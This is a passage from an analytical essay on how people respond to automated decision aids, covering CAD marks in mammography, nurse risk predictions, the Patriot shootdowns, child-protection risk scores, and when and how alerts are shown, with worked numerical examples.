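Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search because accuracy rose while radiologists looked at less of the breast and took about as long to read. The marks did not lead them to the lesion any sooner. Radiologists had to activate the marks, so they may often have found the lesion already and then looked longer because of the mark. If so, much of the benefit came from radiologists dismissing fewer cancers, which matches the finding from chest X-rays that readers look at many of the nodules they miss.

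The same change could harm a woman whose cancer has no mark. The radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, about a seventh less, and the reduction presumably came mostly from unmarked areas. This does no harm if those areas are healthy, and experts can rule out a lot of tissue without looking straight at it, but a radiologist has a smaller chance of seeing a cancer in an area that gets less attention.

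As in the Swedish screening trial, an overall average could hide this. Suppose the software left 5 of the 75 cancers unmarked. Twelve radiologists would then produce only 60 readings of unmarked cancers. If detection in those readings fell from 80% to 60%, the 12 additional misses would lower the overall detection rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and that rate could still rise from 82% to 87%. The high share of cancers may also have kept the radiologists more alert than they would be in screening.

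Gommers acknowledges that relying on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers. But she thinks the risk is relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). That comparison is reassuring about how often the software is wrong, but it doesn't show how radiologists respond to its errors.

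Suppose the software and the radiologist each miss 15% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated. If she searches as carefully as she would alone, they both miss only about 2% of cancers. If she looks only where the software has placed marks, at least 15% go undetected. Her own search helps most in unmarked areas, where the marks give her the least reason to look.

### Second and incidental findings

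The mammograms in Kunar's experiments contained at most one mass, but a real chest scan may show both a lung nodule and a broken rib. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality makes people more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops. Many researchers now call these errors "subsequent search misses", because readers often keep searching and still overlook the second abnormality. Those readers may be looking for more of the same kind, or still be thinking about the first.

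A mark could make it riskier to stop searching early. In the simple search model, a radiologist who finds the nodule unaided has already inspected about half of the image, so there is a roughly even chance that she has looked at the rib. If a mark takes her straight to the nodule, she has inspected almost nothing else. Stopping is also more tempting when the mark matches her own judgment, because the case feels solved.

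Incidental findings, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan, may also go unmarked. Software that looks for lung nodules will not mark a broken rib, however obvious it is. A radiologist who takes the unmarked ribs as cleared is wrongly assuming that the software checked them. Nicoll describes search with an imperfect aid as two tasks, one for targets the system can identify and one for those it cannot. In the thesis's game, the rare threats were targets the system could not identify, like the rib in this example.

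The screen could list what the software has assessed, which would at least make its limits visible. A department could also ask radiologists to check the remaining organs in a fixed order after they deal with a marked finding. This would take some of the time the mark saved, but radiologists would spend it on the areas they are most likely to neglect.

To find out whether marks cause such misses, a researcher would need to show radiologists three versions of the same scan: without the nodule, with the nodule unmarked, and with the nodule marked. If radiologists miss the rib more often in the second version than in the first, the nodule itself is distracting them. Any further increase in the third is due to the mark.

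### Marking a place or flagging the whole image

Kunar and Watson suggest that software might do less harm if it reported only whether an image looked suspicious. The reader would then have to search the whole image, with no red box to capture her attention.

*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) reports a baggage-screening experiment that compared a green circle around a suspicious item with a green border around the whole X-ray image. Each aid came in a more reliable and a less reliable version. People relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border. They also did better when the circle was more reliable, but a more reliable border helped little.

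The difference may come from how easily people can check each aid. If a bag contains 20 objects that each take 0.4 seconds to inspect, a screener can reject a wrong circle in 0.4 seconds. To reject a wrong border, she has to inspect all 20 objects, which takes 8 seconds, and she still may have missed a knife. People who use circles therefore get quicker and clearer evidence of when to trust the software.

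In a second session, Goh removed the aids. People who had used an aid did better than those who had always worked alone, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. They had spent more time looking at the marked items, which may have taught them what to look for. This suggests that marks don't necessarily erode a person's own skill, at least over two sessions.

These results favour the circle for finding the item inside it. A border might still be safer for a bag with two weapons, because it gives the screener no reason to stop after finding the first. Neither helps when the software wrongly classifies a bag as harmless, because the bag is then left unmarked. The effect of a flag also depends on the information it gives. *The message matters* reports that changes to a yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers.

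### Size, number and reliability

Some products draw a larger mark where the evidence is stronger. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied eight trained readers at two British screening centres. The readers looked at each mammogram without marks, then saw the marks and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. When a mark correctly showed a mass, readers recalled 94% of women if the mark was large and 71% if it was small. Among healthy women with mass marks, they recalled 10% if the mark was large and 5% if it was small.

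The larger marks may have influenced the readers, or the abnormalities under them may have been more obvious. We can't tell which, because the study did not show readers the same mammogram with marks of different sizes. The same problem affects the finding that readers recalled 82% of cancers with a correctly placed mark and only 15% of those without one. The software had correctly marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists found at the original screening but only 17% of those diagnosed later, some of which were probably barely visible.

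Gilbert and colleagues argue that missing marks did not mislead the readers, because they recalled 29 women whose cancers had no correctly placed mark. Readers therefore sometimes looked beyond the marks, but they did not recall 164 others, and the study cannot show how many of those cancers they would have caught without the software.

Nearly two-thirds of the healthy women had at least one mark. In a screening programme with 4 cancers per 1,000 women, about 160 healthy women would have marks for every woman with cancer. Readers may then dismiss some correct marks along with the false ones. Software with fewer false marks would reduce this problem, but readers might trust unmarked areas more.

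In Kunar's experiments, the software correctly marked 60% of cases of one particular cancer. Volunteers missed 5.6% of those and about 20% of the rest, for an average miss rate of 11.5%. If the software had correctly marked 80% and volunteers had done no worse on either group, the average would have fallen to 8.5%. Volunteers might trust more accurate software more and so miss more of the cancers it fails to mark correctly, but this would cancel the gain only if their miss rate for those cancers rose to 35%. Greater accuracy would probably still reduce misses, but by less than a supplier would calculate from the software's performance alone.

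Marks can help even when they don't show which item is the target. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman asked people to find a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, and sometimes drew a yellow square around every letter. With the squares, people missed fewer of the faintest Ts. Eye tracking showed that their gaze landed closer to the letters and that they skipped fewer of the faint targets. In most of the remaining misses, people looked at the T and moved on. In one of the two experiments, the squares also slowed the search for clearly visible targets.

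Marking every candidate the same way gives people no reason to neglect any of them. This would suit a map with 24 vehicles better than a mammogram, which has no obvious list of places to mark. It also works only if the software finds every vehicle, because an unmarked vehicle would be even easier to overlook.

Marks also take up space on the image. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) describe a trade-off: drawing information over the scene adds clutter, but putting it on a handheld screen makes people look back and forth. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues found that correct highlighting helped people search existing, poorly laid-out Space Shuttle displays. Part of a mark's benefit may therefore come from making up for a bad layout, so it is sometimes better to improve the display first.

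### Warning people that marks can be wrong

The easiest remedy is to warn people that a mark may be wrong. Kunar and Watson tested this in three experiments, each with 40 volunteers searching mammograms. In the first, half were told that marks greatly help people find cancers and half that a wrong mark was likely to make them miss one, but the two groups made the same errors.

The second experiment used much stronger instructions. One group was told that the marks were accurate and that they should use them. The other was told that the marks were often incorrect, followed by "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection). The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, though the evidence for this was weak. They also raised fewer false alarms, and they missed no more cancers than the other group when the mark was right.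 The wrong marks still affected people who had been told to ignore them.

In that experiment, half of the images contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancers in 10% of images, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. The warning did not reduce misses of unmarked cancers in any of the experiments. People warned about wrong marks can check the box more sceptically, but finding an unmarked cancer requires a longer search of an image that looks harmless. Kunar had more success reducing misses by showing the marks only after a first look.

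The comparison group in the second and third experiments was told to use the marks, so some of the difference may come from that encouragement rather than from the warning. A hospital is unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore software it has bought. It could tell them how accurate the software is, but this may make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* describes an experiment with seven conditions, which varied how accurate the marks were and whether people knew their accuracy. Of the 200 mammograms, 12 showed cancer. People made worse decisions when they knew how accurate the marks were.

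## Scores, colours and recommendations

A score, colour or recommendation for a whole case doesn't show the operator where to check, just as the border around a whole X-ray didn't in the baggage experiment. If she doubts the system's output, she has to assess the case again herself.

Suppose a hospital uses software to spot patients who are getting worse, and from hours of heart rates, blood pressures and lab results it computes a 62% chance that a patient will soon need emergency care. A nurse can read that number at a glance, but it hides differences between patients. One patient at 62% may have a rapidly falling oxygen level, while another has had the same mildly abnormal readings for days. A colour code hides even more of these differences. If the display turns red at 60%, a patient at 61% looks the same as one at 95% but different from one at 59%.

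A recommendation, like a cut-off, also depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If the hospital considers a missed emergency four times as bad as an unnecessary call to the doctor, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above 20%. The software would therefore recommend a call for a patient with a 25% chance, although three out of four such patients do not need one. A nurse who sees only "call the doctor" can't tell whether the chance is 25% or 95%.

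A nurse may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have an emergency, and a raised heart rate is three times as common among them as among other patients. A raised heart rate then changes the odds of an emergency from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance. Software that used only the heart rate would also show 25%, so a nurse who has already noticed the heart rate should learn nothing from the score. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she triples the odds again to 9:9 and arrives at 50%.

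### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Morey, Rayo and Woods, of Ohio State University, measured how strongly such a signal affects judgement in a study that *npj Digital Medicine* published in June 2025. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, under four display conditions:

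- no AI help
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Every display also showed the patient's vital signs and lab results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they rated the emergencies higher than the other patients.

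Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages measure how much AI changed the gap between participants' concern for emergencies and their concern for other patients. If unaided nurses gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, for example, the gap would be 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen it to 4.8. At 100% worse there would be no gap, and at 120% worse the nurses would be slightly more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

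Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so they could also mislead. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Because the number and the bar were shown together, it is unclear how much of the influence came from the colour.

The software did badly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so in principle each could have made up for the other's mistakes. Instead, nurses who saw a misleading prediction got those easy cases wrong. Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods do not think that they were lazy or had chosen to leave the decision to the software.

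The results describe the two extremes, and most predictions in a hospital would fall between them. If every prediction either improved nurses' performance by about 60%, like the best ones, or worsened it by about 108%, like the most misleading ones, the software would help on average as long as fewer than 36% were misleading. With 10% misleading, average performance would rise by 43%, but for one patient in ten the nurses would have lost all ability to recognise an emergency. The average would hide this loss, which is the researchers' main argument for testing people and software together.

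Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how much experience protects people. Participants also could not look at the patient in person, which is often how a nurse discovers that a score is wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after its software classified them as missiles. The first, on 22 March, was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. The symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about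 one minute to decide, and the missile they launched killed both airmen in the Tornado.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers such queries. The British inquiry agreed that the device had a fault but found several other causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

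The number of friendly aircraft in the sky was also evidence against the classification. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile symbols alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been friendly aircraft. The comparison is rough, because the nine were not anti-radiation missiles and the crew could not have known the final totals. But a symbol that looks the same however many friendly aircraft are flying does not show the crew how likely it is to be wrong.

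Talbert's view that the crews could see the contradicting evidence only partly fits the Tornado case. The missing reply supported the classification, and the crew could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them identify the aircraft as friendly.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the first shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after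 launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army, calls that conclusion hindsight bias and says the crews did what they had been trained to do.

The F-18 case shows how much the outcome depends on what the system does if the operator does nothing. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the fourth level, the computer suggests one action. At the fifth, it carries out the action if the operator approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. A wrong classification is more dangerous at the sixth level, because the computer will act on it unless the operator notices the error before the time runs out.

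### Hotline workers who overrode wrong scores

Other professionals have resisted wrong scores. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its child-protection hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The workers decide which families to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

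A technical fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a record, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced.

The workers took the score into account. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones than before. Yet they often acted as if they knew the correct score. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared. The results of the visits supported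 these choices. In the 11 to 15 group, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, not much below the 66% for all families with the label. Needing a supervisor's approval to override the label may have discouraged them from doing so.

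De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include. They could also open the county's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret those records. Workers who start after the software arrives may not be as good at this.

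The nurses also had the underlying data on their screens, so access to data cannot fully explain the difference. A hotline worker who saw a low score and a long family history could tell that something was wrong, whereas a nurse had to recognise that the software had misinterpreted correct readings, with no other source to check against. The hotline workers were also professionals making real decisions, and most of the county's wrong scores were only slightly wrong. The two studies do not show which of these differences mattered most.

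A randomised trial in another American county suggests that a score can help even when workers do not follow it closely. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of about five child-protection workers access to a similar score for some families but not for others. The total sample was 4,681. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. When they had the score, teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children.

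The teams' notes suggest this may be because, when they had the score, their discussions focused more on information it did not capture, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The score may have saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone, but they had to use a statistical model for this because the county could not let software decide by itself. The trial did not test how much the group discussion contributed.

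### "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely"

Designers often have to choose the words for a signal as well as its colour. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar gave 152 volunteers without medical training a written message beside each mammogram instead of a mark on it. Each volunteer searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer, in one of four groups:

| When the software suspected a cancer | When it did not |
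|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | No message |
| "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The software correctly warned of 20 of the 30 cancers and gave false warnings on 90 of the 270 healthy images. Volunteers relied on it too much even without a box to capture their attention. Overall, they missed more cancers when there was no warning and raised more false alarms when there was one. The difference in misses was larger with "present" than with "likely".

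Volunteers who saw a message on every image missed more cancers than those who saw only warnings. The message "Cancer Absent" may have given them a reason to stop searching. The label "normal" may have had the same effect on the radiologists who reported chest X-rays in a median of 12 seconds.

The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest missed the fewest cancers, with no more false alarms than the other groups, even though 90 of its 110 warnings were wrong. An accurate message would have been "18% chance of cancer". Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the "Cancer Present" version in clinics. But the volunteers took part for about half an hour, and a radiologist who sees more than four false warnings for every true one for months may start to ignore them.

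The comparison with "likely" is also shaky. When only suspicious images had a message, volunteers missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of the cancers with no message. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, which did not occur in the other "likely" group.

### Information with and without a recommendation

Software could also organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the operator. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers from six US health systems. The providers listened to spoken reports on 12 badly injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and the providers then had another 30 seconds to answer.

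In three cases they had no help. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal and changing vital signs. In the other six, the same display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Display | Correct, if settled during the report | Correct, if settled afterwards | Odds of a correct answer compared with no help (95% confidence interval) |
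|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 56% | 55% | – |
| Information only | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |

Only the display with recommendations was significantly better than no help. But it was not significantly better than the information alone, so the study does not show that the recommendations were needed.

The recommendations also probably did not cause most of the improvement. After a correct recommendation appeared, providers changed a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times in 306 decisions. The two displays were identical until the end of the report, yet providers were already doing better on the cases that would end with a recommendation (64% against 55%). Counting the 15 changed answers as early mistakes would narrow that difference but not remove it. Chance or easier cases may explain some of the rest.

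Providers' accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions with correct and wrong recommendations, but the wrong ones had little opportunity to mislead them. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, providers moved on before it appeared. In another 55, they had already chosen an answer and kept it.

Eighteen providers told the researchers they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. Some providers worried about legal trouble if they overruled the software and the patient did badly. One junior surgeon expected to be afraid of going against it. A recommendation can therefore outweigh other evidence even when the operator doubts it, because she may have to justify her decision only if she ignores the recommendation.

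### Categories, ranges and trends

Broad categories such as low, medium and high risk avoid the false precision of a score such as 62%, but they can leave operators unsure what to do. A doctor whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed about the trauma display asked of "medium risk", "is it recommended, or is it not?" Categories also have the same problem at their boundaries as colours.

A range, such as 40% to 80%, would show the nurse that a patient's score is uncertain, perhaps because a lab result is missing. Direct tests of ranges with operators are hard to find. The closest evidence is the "Cancer Likely" message, which reduced the difference in misses between cancers with and without a warning but did not reduce misses overall. A range also helps only if the software can detect the uncertainty. In Allegheny County, the model treated the false zeros as real data, so it could have put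 a narrow range around a wrong score.

Raw trends would let the nurse see that a heart rate has been rising for hours, whatever the score. Six of the nine doctors in the trauma interviews preferred designs that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time. The nursing study shows that putting vital signs somewhere on the same screen as a red bar is not enough. It does not show whether the vital signs would have more influence if they were as large and colourful as the bar, or if the bar were small and grey. A hospital could test this by giving nurses the same misleading predictions in each design. A display could also hide the score until the nurse has recorded her own view.

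Written explanations help only if people read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 members of the public to predict which university students would drop out. After giving a first answer, participants saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or text. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants shown it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with these participants' first answer, so they had little reason to read on. With the AI's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but they would have scored about 73% by copying its suggestion every time.

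Adding a text explanation to a suggestion roughly quadrupled the time people spent on their final answer. A nurse with several patients may not have that time. Showing the inputs behind a score is quicker, and might have exposed the zeros in Allegheny County. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, which had let them catch the errors. A link from each input to its original record would make checking easier, though workers would still have to click on it.

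## When the advice appears

A hospital can show a nurse a patient's risk score as soon as she opens the record, only after she has written down her own view, when she asks for it, or only when she seems to have overlooked something. Showing the score immediately can save her time, but it influences her judgement from the start. If she records her own view first, the score can't influence that view, but she may then be reluctant to change her mind.

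### Marks before or after a first look

Kunar compared three of these timings in two 2022 experiments, each with 20 volunteers who had no medical training. The volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions, in separate sessions, and one image in ten contained a cancer. As in the earlier mammogram experiments with marks, 60% of the cancers had a correct red box, and some healthy images had a box too.

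In the second experiment, the boxes appeared either with the mammogram or after volunteers had given a first answer, which they could then change. Volunteers missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared with the mammogram and 21% when they appeared after the first answer. False alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place, and the delay made no significant difference for cancers without a box.

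The delay made volunteers miss more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% instead of 6%. They saw the same boxes in both conditions, so some of them must have seen a correct box and kept their first answer of "no cancer". Kunar suggests that people favoured the judgement they had already made, or that a box is easier to disregard once they have studied the image.

Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the software is right. With 60% of cancers correctly marked, the extra misses that the delay causes among them raise the overall miss rate by 3 percentage points. For the overall rate still to fall by 8 points, the miss rate among the other cancers must have fallen by about 27 points. If those differences stayed the same, the delay would stop lowering the overall miss rate once the software correctly marked about 85% of cancers, or about 75% if the overall rates are simple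 averages of the three kinds of case. More accurate software strengthens the case for showing marks at once, unless readers respond by trusting it more.

The source of the improvement is also unclear. Volunteers answered only "present" or "absent" and did not have to point to the cancer, so if a box in the wrong place persuaded someone to change her answer to "present", the cancer counted as found. The response times fit this explanation. First answers took 1.25 seconds on average and second answers 0.52 seconds, which leaves little time for a fresh search. But people who were persuaded by wrong boxes should also have raised more false alarms on healthy images, and they did not. Kunar calls the pattern puzzling and says future experiments should ask people to point to the cancer.

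Kunar still recommends showing marks after the reader's first look in all clinical settings, a sequence US regulators already required for mammography at the time. Two experiments with students who looked at each image for a second or two are limited support for such a broad recommendation.

### Expecting a second check

A radiologist who knows that the computer's marks are coming may search less carefully before they appear. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 non-experts and tracked the eye movements of 48 of them. The participants searched artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can indicate breast cancer. Each person searched 100 images with no marks and 100 in which marks appeared after a first look.

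People looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. They then found more of the marked targets than they had without help. Their detection of unmarked targets did not differ significantly, so the less thorough first look did no measurable harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because software that marks most targets leaves few unmarked ones to compare.

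Kunar argues that the lower miss rate with delayed marks counts against this worry. But that experiment compared delayed marks only with immediate ones, whereas Du-Crow and colleagues compared the first look with a search done without software. A first look can be less thorough than an unaided search and still lead to fewer misses than showing the marks immediately.

Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of cancers when working alone, but only 70% on her first look when she knows that software will then mark suspected cancers. The software marks 85% of the cancers she found and 85% of those she missed, and she accepts nine out of ten correct marks on the ones she missed. She then finds 97% of the marked cancers and 70% of the unmarked ones, or about 93% overall. The software improves detection for most patients with cancer, but lowers it from 80% to 70% for those whose cancers it doesn't mark.

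The example also shows how a study could exaggerate the benefit. If researchers compared her answers before and after the marks appeared, they would report a gain of 23 percentage points, but the true gain over working alone is 13. Du-Crow and colleagues warn that studies should allow for this. A hospital might also encourage thorough first looks by recording the first answers and reviewing some of them.

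### Advice on request

In Kunar's first experiment, volunteers either saw the boxes at once or could ask for them after giving an answer. When they had to ask, they did so on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Much of this difference would be expected if people mostly worked without the software.

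Volunteers were not significantly more likely to request the boxes when they most needed help. They requested them on 40% of images with a cancer and 35% of those without. Someone who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to feel unsure about the image.

Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tested a version in which people clicked on a suspicious spot to find out whether the software had marked it, and with what confidence. Just over 40 non-experts took part. They searched about as much of the image with the software as without it (66% against 65%), so this timing did not seem to make them careless, but they found no more targets (66% against 67%). The software had correctly marked 36 of the 40 targets, and the typical person opened only 15 of those marks. When people did open a correct mark, they usually acted on it.

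Marks that appear only on request can help only with places the operator already suspects, so they can't direct a radiologist to a cancer she never saw. They could stop her from dismissing one she has looked at. Radiologists often dismiss abnormalities they have looked at, which may be why they seem to gain more than novices do. Du-Crow and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy (AUC) rose from 0.83 to 0.86 with marks on request, without an increase in the number of women recalled for tests. Radiologists in an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues also improved with marks they had to activate, but they might request marks less often in real screening, where nearly every mammogram is normal.

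A hospital also cannot assume that people will ask for AI advice more often when the decision matters more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants requested AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers.

### Alerts after a possible oversight

Software can also withhold its advice until the operator's answer suggests that she has missed something. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied this approach with 119 radiologists in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram. If a radiologist using the software judged a mammogram normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. She could then change her answer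 or keep it.

| | Women |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 |
| Alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for tests after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Diagnosed with cancer after an accepted alert | 204 |

The alert appeared for fewer than 1 woman in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015) summarises an older study in which radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the marks. The German radiologists still rejected just over half of the alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

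The alerts added little reading time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for the highly suspicious mammograms and 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified. If each alert added about 70 seconds, the 2,233 alerts added around 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer found. This is a rough estimate, since suspicious mammograms would take longer to read even without an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, but the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have caught some of them. Of the 204, 61 may matter less than the rest because they were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive.

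Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, without recalling more women. The alert's timing can't explain all of this difference, because the software also labelled 59% of the mammograms "normal" before anyone read them, and radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, and some preferred it for mammograms labelled "normal", so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

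This kind of alert also depends on the software recognising the cancer. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the mammograms that the software had labelled "normal", and no alert would have appeared if the radiologists had missed those cancers.

### Cues that follow the operator's gaze

A commander who watches several screens for hours gives no answers for software to check, but an eye tracker can record where he looks. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested alerts based on eye tracking with 25 students, most of them in military training. In a simulated command centre with three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display, each student used three drones to help protect a convoy. When an important change occurred, the software displayed a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the student did not look at the relevant area within 3 seconds.

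Each student completed one trial with the cues and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late air strikes the student reported. Scores were significantly higher with the cues, but only among students who did the trial without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both trials.

Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. Suppose the cues add 5 points and practice adds 5. Students who start without cues would score 10 points higher in their second trial. Those who start with cues would lose 5 points when the cues disappear and gain 5 from practice, so their scores would stay the same. Jei and colleagues also consider it possible that the cues helped only people who already knew the task, which would produce much the same results. They recommend an experiment in which each person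 works under only one condition.

The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to decide after an interruption, and 88% of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Part of the score came from reporting late strikes, which one of the cues showed directly. The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much such a system would help a trained commander.

Even a system that works well can alert the commander only to missed events that its designers listed as important. Here these included the loss of a drone, the convoy entering enemy range, a broken communication link and a late strike. If civilians blocked the convoy's alternative route, no cue would appear, however long the commander overlooked them. He might even be less likely to notice them if he had learned to expect a cue for every important event.

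Operators can also look at an event without noticing it. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, readers had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed, so a cue that appears only when the reader hasn't looked would not have appeared for most of those nodules. The German alert can catch such misses because it responds to the radiologist's answer.

### Support before a decision is needed

Airline pilots think about where they could land long before anything goes wrong. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested software that supports this preparation. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots faced three problems that forced them to choose another airport: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination. All of them had a table of nearby airports with details such as weather, runways and fuel. There were four versions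 of the software, each used by eight pilots:

- the table alone, available once the problem occurred
- recommendations, which named up to three airports once the problem occurred
- continuous support, which highlighted possible difficulties such as wet runways throughout the flight but never recommended an airport
- continuous support during the flight, followed by recommendations once the problem occurred

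The researchers designed the closure of Hamburg airport to catch pilots who relied too much on the software. It recommended Hanover without accounting for the other diverted flights that would fill that airport. Of the eight pilots in each group, one with the table alone chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with six given recommendations alone, four given continuous support and three given both. Only the increase with recommendations alone was statistically significant, and with groups this small, the difference between six and three could easily be chance.

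Continuous support could also mislead. The software highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Many pilots considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, much as nurses did with a red bar.

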